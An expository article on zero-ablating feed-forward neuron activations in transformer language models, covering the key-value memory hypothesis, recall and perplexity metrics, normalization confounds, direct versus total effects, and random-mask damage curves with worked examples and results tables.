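# Zeroing feed-forward activations in language models: the method, its confounds, and what it shows about stored facts

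## Feed-forward layers and the residual stream

To zero feed-forward activations, researchers run a trained language model on a text, hold some of the activations (the numbers its feed-forward layers compute) at zero, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. Feed-forward layers contain roughly two-thirds of a typical model's parameters, and many researchers suspect that they also store its factual knowledge. If a model normally completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" but stops doing so when some activations are zeroed, those activations had something to do with the answer. Determining their exact role is harder and requires knowing what they do in an ordinary run.

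### One running vector per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. It starts with a learned vector for each token, called the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. At any point in the stack, the vector at each position is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

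Each block adds to that vector twice. The attention layer goes first, adding a vector that it assembles from other positions in the text, and this is the only step at which information passes from one token to another. The feed-forward layer (also FFN or MLP) then adds a vector that depends on this position alone. If r is the residual stream when it enters a block:

r′ = r + (output of attention)

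r″ = r′ + FFN(x), where x is a normalized copy of r′

Normalization here means rescaling the vector to a standard size before a layer uses it.

In the prompt "The capital of Poland is", the vector at "is" starts out as the embedding of that word and contains no information about Poland. Attention layers bring in information from the positions of "capital" and "Poland", feed-forward layers transform the mixture, and by the last block the vector has to favor "Warsaw" as the next token. The model then normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalized vector is that token's score, or logit. A softmax converts the logits to probabilities by dividing each token's exp(logit) by the sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary.

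Layers only add to the stream, so information persists, as Elhage and colleagues point out, unless a later layer deletes it by adding the opposite vector. Addition also makes it possible to isolate what one layer, or one small part of a layer, contributed. This separation is not exact, because the final normalization depends on the whole vector and so makes the effect of each contribution depend on all the others.

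### What a feed-forward layer adds

A feed-forward layer consists of many small units that work side by side. Each unit is a neuron, and what it does takes two steps: compute one number from x, then add a fixed vector multiplied by that number. The number is the neuron's activation, mᵢ. The fixed vector is its write vector, vᵢ. The whole layer is the sum over its neurons:

FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ + b

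The last term, b, is a constant bias that many models leave out. The write vectors are weights, so they stay the same for every text, and only the activations change from token to token. Much of this research used the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. It has 12 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons in all.

Older and newer models differ in how they compute mᵢ. In the older form, each neuron has one vector of input weights, kᵢ, and one nonlinear function f:

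mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

This formula again leaves out a bias. In the original transformer, f was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 and BERT (a 2018 model that fills in blanks in text) use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing this with a product of two terms. Each neuron now has two vectors of input weights, a gate vector gᵢ and an "up" vector uᵢ:

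mᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the SwiGLU layer, which the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Google's Gemma models use a similar layer with GELU in place of SiLU. Shazeer did not explain why the product works better and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

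The gated layer has three weight matrices, while the older one had two. To compare them fairly at the same parameter count, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. For a stream of d dimensions, a standard feed-forward layer has about 8d² weights and an attention layer about 4d², so the feed-forward layer holds about two-thirds of their combined weights.

The product has two consequences for switching neurons off. The first concerns the definition of "the activation", which in a gated layer could mean the gate's output or the whole product. The sum above only works with the product. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) also uses the product, defining the activation as whatever enters the layer's last matrix, which holds the write vectors.

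The other consequence is that a gated neuron can subtract its write vector as well as add it, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add its vector or contribute nothing. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative when gᵢ · x is large and positive and uᵢ · x is large and negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress this point in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, a study of 12 gated models. So in a current model, switching off one neuron may remove support for a token in one sentence and opposition to the same token in another.

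### The key-value memory reading

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) linked this algebra to facts in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, where they noticed that the sum over neurons has nearly the same form as a lookup table. The input weights kᵢ act as a key. If x matches the key, the activation is large, and the layer returns a large amount of the value vᵢ. On this reading, the key detects a pattern in the text so far, and the value promotes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

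Their evidence came from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 10 neurons in each layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in each set of passages and found at least one for every neuron. Some patterns were trivial. For example, the top passages for one neuron in the first layer all ended in the word "substitutes". Neurons in higher layers tended to respond to topics. The top passages for one neuron in the last layer, for example, were about television shows.

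The evidence about outputs is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each write vector by the unembedding to see which token it favored most, then checked whether that token came next in the passage that most activated the neuron. It almost never did in the first ten layers. In the upper layers agreement rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority. Single neurons also usually don't determine a layer's top token. In at least 68% of cases, that token was not the top token of any individual neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so if the layer is a memory, each lookup combines hundreds of entries.

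A follow-up from an overlapping group, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what one entry does to the prediction. Let eₜ be the unembedding row of token t. Adding mᵢvᵢ to the stream changes that token's logit by mᵢ(eₜ · vᵢ), and so multiplies its probability, before the softmax rescales everything to sum to one, by

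exp(mᵢ (eₜ · vᵢ))

The factor eₜ · vᵢ is fixed by the weights and determines which tokens the neuron promotes, while mᵢ determines how strongly it does so on a given input. The derivation ignores the final normalization, but a separate check showed that the findings hold when it is included. One write vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Across a sample of GPT-2's write vectors, annotators linked 37% of the top-scoring tokens to some shared concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

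The key-value reading suggests how a feed-forward layer could store facts. Suppose a neuron's input weights match a vector carrying both "Poland" and "capital of", and its write vector raises "Warsaw". That neuron would hold the fact in a fairly literal sense, and setting its activation to zero should make the model lose this fact and little else. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that feed-forward memories store factual knowledge, and they looked in BERT for the "knowledge neurons" that express it. The key-value reading is a hypothesis, and it is the reason people began ablating these layers in search of facts. Whether single neurons store facts is disputed. *Darkness Visible* (2026), for instance, argues that a late feed-forward layer routes information and does not retrieve facts.

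This reading fits gated layers less neatly. In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) treat the up vector as the key and the gate as a factor that strengthens or weakens it. They also criticize the earlier evidence as indirect because it relies on matching keys to passages of text by hand. A feed-forward layer in the middle of a model receives a mixture of everything the previous layers added, so the "query" to the memory can't be put into words. They instead trained new models whose feed-forward layers take only the bare token embedding as input, which makes the lookup interpretable but leaves the question open for ordinary models.

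Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the raw neurons of ordinary feed-forward layers with the features that sparse autoencoders find, in models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that break a model's internal vectors into simpler parts. The neurons and the features were about equally interpretable. But on a test of how well a few units predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, the neurons of a middle layer of Llama 3.1 scored 0.876, and those of a randomly initialized model scored 0.837. A random network has learned no facts, so a neuron that tracks a recognizable property is weak evidence of stored knowledge.

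### Asking a model for a fact

To test recall, researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Poland, capital, Warsaw), and turn it into a sentence with the object missing. The prompt "The capital of Poland is" doesn't contain "Warsaw", so a model that supplies the word must get it from its weights, which is called parametric recall. One sentence per fact is a poor test, since a model may complete one phrasing correctly and fail on another. The dataset that Dai and colleagues used has 27,738 facts in 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 sentence templates per relation.

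A model can answer correctly without recalling the answer from memory. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) proposed two conditions under which a correct answer very probably does show recall. The prompt must have only one correct continuation, whatever the context, and all of its words must be needed to determine that continuation. "It's raining cats and" fails the second condition, because a model could predict "dogs" from "cats" alone. Idioms such as "make a mountain out of a" meet both. Factual prompts usually don't fully meet them. "The capital of Poland is" can correctly continue with "a" or "located", and for another factual prompt in the same paper, "The native language of Jean Marais is", a model could partly guess the answer from the name Jean.

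Zeroing can also remove a fact only if the model could recall it to begin with, so Haviv and colleagues sorted their prompts separately for each model, by whether that model completed them correctly in an ordinary run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts and found that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, got 49.0% of them right.

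Even a well-chosen prompt tests more than one ability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example "The Colosseum is in". To answer "Rome", a model has to detect that the sentence is in English, that it gives a location, and that its subject is the Colosseum. Ablating activations that matter for any of these will make the answer worse.

### Measuring recall and general ability

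The crudest measure is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right token comes out on top. Where the answer spans several tokens, researchers often score only the first. Rank is finer: the position of the right token when all tokens are sorted by probability, which Haviv and colleagues count from zero. Then there is the probability itself, and the logit difference, which is the right token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer, say "Berlin". The softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so the logit difference equals the logarithm of their ratio:

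logit(Warsaw) − logit(Berlin) = ln [ P(Warsaw) / P(Berlin) ]

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose only three tokens have a non-negligible probability, with logits of 5 for "Warsaw", 3 for "Kraków" and 2 for "Berlin".

| | Top token | Rank of "Warsaw" | P(Warsaw) | Logit difference, Warsaw − Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | Warsaw | 0 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Ablation lowers "Warsaw" to 3.5 | Warsaw | 0 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
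| Ablation lifts "the" to 6 | the | 1 | 0.26 | 3 |

In the middle row, the logit difference between Warsaw and Berlin has halved, but accuracy is unchanged. In the last row, the logit difference is unchanged, but the probability of Warsaw has collapsed and the fact counts as lost when measured by accuracy. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. However, someone has to choose the wrong answer for the comparison, and the result holds only for that pair. They also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution over tokens has moved from that of the ordinary run. It is zero when nothing has changed, but it does not show whether a change is for better or worse.

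For general language ability the standard measure is perplexity on ordinary text that the model did not see in training. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of ln P(each actual token, given the tokens before it) )

A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity is better, and small differences can matter. In Shazeer's experiments, the SwiGLU layer lowered log-perplexity on a fill-in task from 1.677 to 1.636, or perplexity from about 5.3 to 5.1. That gain was large enough to help change how the field builds models.

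Perplexity measures a model's general ability only if it is computed on general text. Dai and colleagues computed it on factual prompts. Before they altered BERT, its perplexity was 28.0 on prompts about people's citizenship and 2,279.0 on prompts about their occupations. A rise of 100 would more than quadruple the citizenship figure but increase the occupation figure by only about 4%.

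## What setting an activation to zero removes

A feed-forward layer adds m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ + b to the residual stream. Zero ablation of neuron i sets mᵢ to zero while the model runs, which removes only the term mᵢvᵢ from this sum. The weights don't change, so the next run is normal unless the researcher intervenes again.

Zeroing one neuron does not change the activations of the others in its layer, because they all compute from the same input x, which the ablation leaves unchanged. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that ablating an attention head, by contrast, generally changes the output of the feed-forward layer in the same block, because the head's output is part of that layer's input. This interaction is exactly zero when researchers ablate only the feed-forward layer, so zeroing a neuron affects other components only from the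 next block onward.

### Choosing positions

A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so "zeroing neuron i" is an incomplete description until someone specifies where. In "The capital of Poland is", a researcher can zero the neuron at "Poland", at "is", or throughout. In pseudocode:

```
choose: layer L, neurons N, prompt positions P,
        continue_in_generation (true or false)

at layer L, for each token position t:
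    m = activations at t          # input to the layer's last matrix
    if t is in the prompt:  ablate = (t is in P)
    else:                   ablate = continue_in_generation
    if ablate:  set m[i] = 0 for every i in N
    add  sum of m[i] * v[i] + b  to the residual stream at t

after the run, remove the intervention
```

The first token position often has to be left out of the ablation. Many attention heads put most of their weight on it when no other position has useful information, so researchers call it an attention sink. Its activations can also be abnormally large. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* zeroes neurons at every position except the first, because zeroing them there would mainly measure damage to the sink.

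Whether the ablation applies during generation doesn't affect a one-token answer like "Warsaw", which the model computes at the last position of the prompt, but it does affect longer answers. When generating text, a model usually reuses what its attention layers computed for earlier tokens. If the ablation covers the prompt but stops when generation begins, new tokens pass through an intact layer but still use prompt computations that the ablation altered. If the ablation starts only after the prompt, the stored prompt computations are intact and only the new tokens are affected.

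### Zeroing weights, layers and blocks

Several other operations have similar names. Some give exactly the same output as zeroing activations, while others look equivalent but give different output. The table assumes a model that normalizes the input of each layer but not its output, as GPT-2 and Llama do.

| Operation | What the model loses | Equivalent to zeroing activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the write vector vᵢ | mᵢvᵢ at every position | Yes, if mᵢ is zero at every position |
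| Zero the neuron's input weights | Its response to the text | Only if the neuron has no input bias |
| Zero the layer's whole output | Every term, and b | Only if the layer has no output bias |
| Skip the block | The attention output and the feed-forward output | No |

Zeroing a write vector affects all positions, including the first one and any generated tokens. An ablation that skips the attention sink therefore cannot be reproduced exactly by editing the weights.

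Zeroing a neuron's input weights may not zero its activation if the neuron has a bias. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for GPT-2's feed-forward layer with one bias inside the nonlinear function and another outside it. When the input weights of a neuron in this layer are zero, its activation is f(bias) on every token, so it stops responding to the text but may still add a fixed vector. In a gated layer without biases, zeroing either the gate vector or the up vector makes the product zero.

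The term "zero-ablation" can refer to zeroing weights as well as activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) uses it for setting 75% or 100% of the weights in a matrix of Gemma 3 1B to zero. Zeroing the whole gate matrix sets every neuron's activation in the layer to zero. If only some of a neuron's input weights are zeroed, the neuron still works but with a different key, so it may respond to the wrong texts.

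Whole-layer ablation is much coarser than neuron ablation. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) zeroed one feed-forward layer at a time while models answered yes-or-no questions about conversations. They called a layer "useful" if accuracy fell without it and "harmful" if accuracy rose. Such a result reflects the combined effect of thousands of neurons. In a model with an output bias b, it also reflects the loss of b, which would have remained if only the layer's activations had been zeroed.

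Skipping a block is the same as zeroing both its attention output and its feed-forward output, so it removes more than zeroing the feed-forward output alone.

### A worked example

In a small example, the residual stream has two dimensions, and the feed-forward layer has three neurons and no bias. At one position, the stream is (1, 0) before the layer adds its output.

| Neuron | Activation | Write vector | Term |
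|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The stream becomes (3.5, 2.5) in the ordinary run and (3.5, 0.5) when neuron 2's activation is set to zero. Zeroing it lowers the second coordinate by 2 and leaves the first unchanged.

But the model normalizes the stream before using it. Most current models use root-mean-square normalization, which divides the vector by

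S = √((r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d²) / d)

and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which is 1 in this example. GPT-2's version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean first. S is 3.04 in the ordinary run and 2.5 after the ablation, so the normalized vectors are about (1.15, 0.82) and (1.40, 0.20).

Suppose this is the last layer, and the unembedding rows of tokens A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their logits are the two coordinates. Token B falls from 0.82 to 0.20, as expected after removing a neuron that promoted it. Neuron 2 wrote nothing along the first axis, so token A rises from 1.15 to 1.40 only because its coordinate is divided by a smaller number.

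Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived a formula that separates the two causes. They wrote it for attention heads, but the algebra is the same for neurons. If S′ is the divisor after the ablation,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the component's own contribution

The component's own contribution is measured with the old divisor. Here S/S′ is 1.22. For token A, the first part adds 0.22 × 1.15 = 0.25 and the second adds nothing. For token B, the first part adds 0.22 × 0.82 = 0.18 and the second subtracts 1.22 × 0.66 = 0.80, for a net loss of 0.62.

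The change in the divisor also affects logit differences. The lead of A over B grows from 0.33 to 1.20, but with the old divisor it would have grown only to 0.99. If an ablation changed only the divisor, it would multiply every logit by the same factor. The tokens would keep their order, but the model would become more or less confident. This would change the probability of the right answer without changing accuracy.

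In a real model, one neuron is among thousands and usually changes the divisor far less than in this example. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured the effect in versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 that judged statements true or false. In each model, they pushed the activations of the one or two neurons that account for about half of the verdict toward, and well beyond, their values on a statement of the opposite kind. S/S′ ranged from 0.89 to 1.16. Changing one further neuron moved the divisor by less than 1%. These were not zero ablations, and Rushing and Nanda warn that zeroing in particular may strongly change the length of the stream. Zeroing a tenth of a model's neurons at once could change it even more.

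### Models that normalize the output

In some models the account has to change earlier, at the layer itself. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the open OLMo 2 models, gives the feed-forward step as

h_out = h + RMSNorm(FFN(h))

Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both the input and the output of the feed-forward layer, according to *LayerRoPE* (2026). These models divide the layer's output, which includes every neuron's term, by its root mean square before adding it to the residual stream. Setting one neuron's activation to zero therefore changes the divisor for all the other neurons in the layer.

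With the same toy numbers, the three terms add up to (2.5, 2.5), which normalizes to (1, 1), so the stream becomes (2, 1). Without neuron 2, they add up to (2.5, 0.5), which normalizes to about (1.39, 0.28), so the stream becomes (2.39, 0.28). The stream's first coordinate has changed before any later layer has used it. It is therefore strictly true only of the sum inside the layer that zeroing mᵢ deletes mᵢvᵢ and nothing else.

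This also affects how researchers measure contributions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) checked whether the contributions of Gemma 2's layers add up to its residual stream. The median relative error was 0.94 when each layer's output was measured before the final normalization step, and below one part in ten million after this was corrected. Zeroing a layer's entire output is safe in these models because the root-mean-square normalization of a zero vector is still zero.

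BERT, in which Dai and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons, has the older layout from the original transformer. There the normalization comes after the addition, as *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) lays out:

h_out = Norm(h + FFN(h))

Any ablation in such a model rescales the entire stream at once. Even if the feed-forward output is zero, h still passes through the normalization with its learned gains, so zeroing the output is not equivalent to skipping the step. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network with this layout, zeroes the outputs of later layers but keeps their normalizations and recomputes the divisors from the altered stream.

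### Direct and total effect

The example so far stops at one layer, but usually more layers follow and respond to the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define two quantities to separate this response from the neuron's own contribution. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when all later layers can respond. The direct effect is the change that would remain if all other layers produced the same outputs as in the ordinary run.

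We can add one more neuron after the toy layer, with ReLU as its nonlinear function and (0, 1) as both its input weights and its write vector. Its activation is then the second normalized coordinate, which is 0.82 in the ordinary run and 0.20 after the ablation. The second coordinate of the final stream drops from 3.32 to 0.70, a loss of 2.62. Neuron 2's own term accounts for 2 of that loss, and the other 0.62 is lost because the added neuron, which was not ablated, now writes less.

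If the later neuron's input weights are (1, 0) instead, its activation rises from 1.15 to 1.40, and the loss is only 1.75. The direct part is 2 in both cases, so the total effect can be larger or smaller than the direct effect, depending on the computation that follows. *How the rest of the network offsets the damage* covers this offsetting separately, including the contribution of normalization.

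Ordinary zero ablation measures an activation's total effect by setting it to zero, letting the run continue, and comparing outputs. To estimate the direct effect, researchers subtract mᵢvᵢ from the final residual stream of the ordinary run and measure the change in the logits. Many skip the ablation and directly calculate how much each component contributes to the logits. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, break down the answers of Llama 3.1 8B this way and note that the method leaves out any effect a component has by changing the input to later layers.

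Papers differ in how they handle the final normalization. McGrath and colleagues hold its divisor at the value from the ordinary run, so the direct effect of neuron 2 on token A is zero. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, recompute the divisor, which would make the effect 0.25. They compared the two calculations for every attention head of the smallest GPT-2 on 1,000 text sequences and found that the results differed by an average of 49% of the effect's size. They then fine-tuned the model to work without any normalization, which slightly reduced its performance, and the discrepancy disappeared.

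Whether the normalization divisor is fixed or free to change seems to matter little for most individual neurons. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of last-layer neurons in GPT-2 with their averages under both conditions. The results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed a great deal for six "entropy neurons". In some cases, the effect with the divisor fixed was only a small fraction of the total effect. Entropy neurons have long write vectors in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. They hardly favor any token, but they lengthen the residual stream vector, which increases the divisor and shrinks all the logits together. Stolfo and colleagues also found such neurons in LLaMA 2 7B and Gemma 2B. Zeroing one can therefore change the probability of "Warsaw" even if the neuron has nothing to do with Poland.

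Zeroing an activation can also affect the output through later attention layers. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), ablating the positive activation of one neuron in GPT-2 made a head in the next layer attend less to the start of the text, which made the head's output vector longer.

McGrath and colleagues point out that only components at the position where the model makes its prediction have a direct path to the output. Components at other positions can affect it only through at least one attention head. Zeroing a neuron at "Poland" therefore has no direct effect on the prediction of "Warsaw" after "is", even if it makes that answer much less likely. Depth also matters. When McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, while the effects of the last layers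 were almost entirely direct.

### What remains in the stream

Zeroing a neuron removes only that neuron's own term from the residual stream, although descriptions of these experiments sometimes suggest that it erases information there. In the worked example, the second coordinate is still 0.5 after the ablation because neuron 3 also writes along that axis. If an earlier layer had written there, its contribution would remain too.

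Zeroing an activation can also leave information at other positions. Suppose a neuron in block 10 helps to write "country in Europe" at the position of "Poland". Attention heads in blocks 1 to 10 run before that neuron, so zeroing it doesn't remove what they have already copied from "Poland" to later positions. Zeroing the neuron only at "is" leaves its output at "Poland" unchanged, and attention in block 11 can still copy that output to later positions.

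Removing a signal from the residual stream itself requires a different intervention. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* uses sparse autoencoders to decompose the residual stream at the end of a block into features, then subtracts the chosen features from the stream, regardless of which earlier layers wrote them. This comes closer to erasing the signal at that point in the model, but how close depends on how well the autoencoder captured the signal, and a later layer may write it again.

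### When the neuron was already silent

The ablation removes the term mᵢvᵢ, so if mᵢ is already zero on a prompt, the output doesn't change. If mᵢ is close to zero, the output usually changes very little. A null result of this kind doesn't show what the neuron does on other prompts. A neuron that supplies "Warsaw" might be inactive throughout "The Colosseum is in", and even a different wording of the question about Poland might fail to activate it.

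Weak terms are common, so zeroing a randomly chosen neuron on any one token will probably remove little. Geva and colleagues looked at cases in GPT-2 where a feed-forward layer lifted the model's eventual answer to first place. They compared the ten neurons with the largest terms in that layer, measured as activation size times write vector length, with ten random ones. On average, each of the top ten raised the answer's logit by 1.3, and each random neuron raised it by 0.01.

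The neuron's ordinary activation is worth recording next to every ablation result because it helps show how much the ablation removed. If |mᵢ| times the length of vᵢ was tiny, the ablation removed very little, and the neuron needs testing on prompts that activate it. If that product was large and the output still did not change, the unembedding may be insensitive to the direction of vᵢ, other neurons may supply the same signal, or later layers may have compensated for the loss.

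## Choosing neurons at random and reading the damage curve

Zeroing one random neuron usually changes very little, so researchers who pick neurons at random zero many at once. Some want to know how many neurons they can zero before the model stops answering correctly. They raise the ablation fraction p, the share of eligible neurons set to zero, and plot a score against p to get a damage curve. Others use random neurons as a control. They have already chosen a set of neurons, such as those that respond most strongly to questions about capitals, and want to know whether zeroing that set does more harm than zeroing the same number of random neurons.

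When neurons are sampled for a damage curve, every eligible neuron should have an equal chance of being chosen, including any that are unusually important. A control sample should instead resemble the targeted set in everything except the property under test.

### What a random mask does to a layer

Take a feed-forward layer without a bias, whose output is y = m₁v₁ + … + mₙvₙ, and zero each neuron independently with probability p. Let zᵢ be 0 if neuron i goes and 1 if it stays. The new output is

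ŷ = z₁m₁v₁ + … + zₙmₙvₙ

On average zᵢ equals 1 − p, so

expected ŷ = (1 − p) y

The error ŷ − y therefore has an average of −py. Around that average, each neuron's term varies with variance p(1 − p)mᵢ²|vᵢ|², and these variances add up because the draws are independent. The expected squared length of a random vector is the squared length of its average plus its variance, which gives

expected |ŷ − y|² = p²|y|² + p(1 − p) × sum of mᵢ²|vᵢ|²

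The p² part is shrinkage, meaning the output keeps its direction but gets shorter. The rest is noise that depends on which neurons the random draw removed.

In the three-neuron example from the previous section, y is (2.5, 2.5), so |y|² is 12.5, and the squared lengths of the three terms add up to 8.5. At p = 0.1, the shrinkage is 0.125 and the noise is 0.765. The noise is larger than the shrinkage until p reaches about 0.4.

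Real layers have thousands of neurons. If their terms were perpendicular to one another, the sum of mᵢ²|vᵢ|² would equal |y|², and the expected squared error would be p|y|². Zeroing 1% of the neurons would then typically move the output by 10% of its length, since √0.01 = 0.1. The error is smaller when the terms reinforce one another and larger when they largely cancel.

This is an average over all possible masks, and a particular mask can be far from it. Because the formula squares the size of each term, a few neurons with very large terms can account for most of the noise. In that case, most masks do less damage than the average and a few do much more.

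Dropout, a training method that zeroes a fresh random set of activations at every step, multiplies the surviving activations by 1/(1 − p). This keeps the expected output equal to y, so the finished network can run with all its neurons and no further adjustment. Lesion studies usually don't rescale the surviving activations. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll and colleagues explain that they want to damage the model, and rescaling would amplify the activations that remain. Rescaling also doesn't necessarily bring the layer closer to its original output. It removes the shrinkage in the expected output but raises the noise to p/(1 − p) times the sum of mᵢ²|vᵢ|². If the terms are perpendicular and p = 0.1, the expected squared error rises from 0.10|y|² to 0.11|y|².

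In models that normalize the layer's output, such as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, the normalization undoes most of the shrinkage, so a random mask mainly changes the output's direction.

### Ninety units against ninety random ones

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used random ablation both as a control and as a probe. They looked for "keystone neurons", a small set on which all of a model's abilities depend. They gave each model four prompts: a multiple-choice question, a math problem, a coding task and a word problem in Chinese. They averaged the size of each unit's activation over the tokens the model generated. They kept the units that ranked among the most active in their own part of the network on all four prompts, then zeroed units from the top of this list, trying several cutoffs.

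They count every channel of every linear projection as a "neuron", including the query, key, value and output projections of attention, not just the hidden units of feed-forward layers. A channel in the last matrix of a feed-forward layer is one coordinate of the layer's output, to which all the hidden units contribute. By this count, Llama 3.1 8B has 1,245,184 neurons.

In the instruction-tuned version of that model, the keystone set has 90 units, or 0.0072% of the total. Zeroing them brought the scores on all four benchmarks to exactly 0. Zeroing 90 random units barely mattered:

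| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MMLU (multiple choice) | Math500 (competition math) | MGSM (multilingual word problems) | EvalPlus (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.713 | 0.496 | 0.792 | 0.532 |
| 90 keystone units zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 random units zeroed | 0.706 | 0.486 | 0.770 | 0.545 |

Zeroing the keystone units reduced scores to 0 in all 19 models that Ji and colleagues tested. The sets ranged from 22 to 11,483 units, and repeating the search with different prompts found largely the same units. Zeroing random sets sometimes lowered scores too. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing 126 random units left MMLU unchanged but cut Math500 from 0.942 to 0.638. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a random set cut Math500 from 0.946 to 0.580. These figures have no error bars, so the drops could reflect unlucky draws or a real fragility of long mathematical answers.

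One further control tested whether the collapse occurred because the keystone units sit in especially important matrices. Ji and colleagues drew the same number of random units from one type of matrix at a time, and Llama's MMLU score stayed between 0.702 and 0.718. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, drawing from the attention keys did the most harm, lowering the Math500 score from 0.748 to 0.628.

Another explanation was that the units have large weights. Zeroing the units with the largest weight norms lowered Llama's Math500 score from 0.496 to 0.295. Qwen's Math500 score fell from 0.748 to 0.108, and its MMLU score fell from 0.757 to 0.452. Large weights could therefore explain much of the damage in Qwen, but not scores of 0.

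The collapse also didn't depend on the number zero. In Llama, Ji and colleagues held each keystone activation at its average over a response, or at its value on the first generated token, and all the scores were again 0. Swapping each keystone unit for a random one from the same layer and matrix had the same result in both models. (*Zero as a replacement value* covers that choice in general.)

The study lacks a control matched on activation size. Ji and colleagues chose the keystone units because they were highly active, and the noise formula implies that zeroing highly active units disturbs a layer more than zeroing typical ones. Their results show that these units matter far more than average units, but not whether they matter more than other units with equally large activations.

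### Reading the sweep

Ji and colleagues zeroed increasingly large random sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to find how many it takes to match the damage from zeroing the keystone units. The last column is perplexity on C4, a collection of web text.

| Ratio | Units zeroed | MMLU | Math500 | MGSM | EvalPlus | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.713 | 0.496 | 0.792 | 0.532 | 11.78 |
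| 0.0001 | 64 | 0.739 | 0.510 | 0.784 | 0.542 | 11.66 |
| 0.001 | 1,408 | 0.705 | 0.478 | 0.802 | 0.537 | 11.98 |
| 0.003 | 4,288 | 0.698 | 0.404 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 12.32 |
| 0.006 | 8,576 | 0.579 | 0.220 | 0.480 | 0.320 | 14.86 |
| 0.008 | 11,392 | 0.518 | 0.106 | 0.340 | 0.349 | 15.55 |
| 0.01 | 14,272 | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.398 | 0.299 | 19.02 |
| 0.03 | 43,136 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 | 142.29 |
| 0.05 | 71,936 | 0.186 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 447.36 |
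| 0.07 | 100,800 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,647.06 |
| 0.10 | 144,064 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,910.34 |

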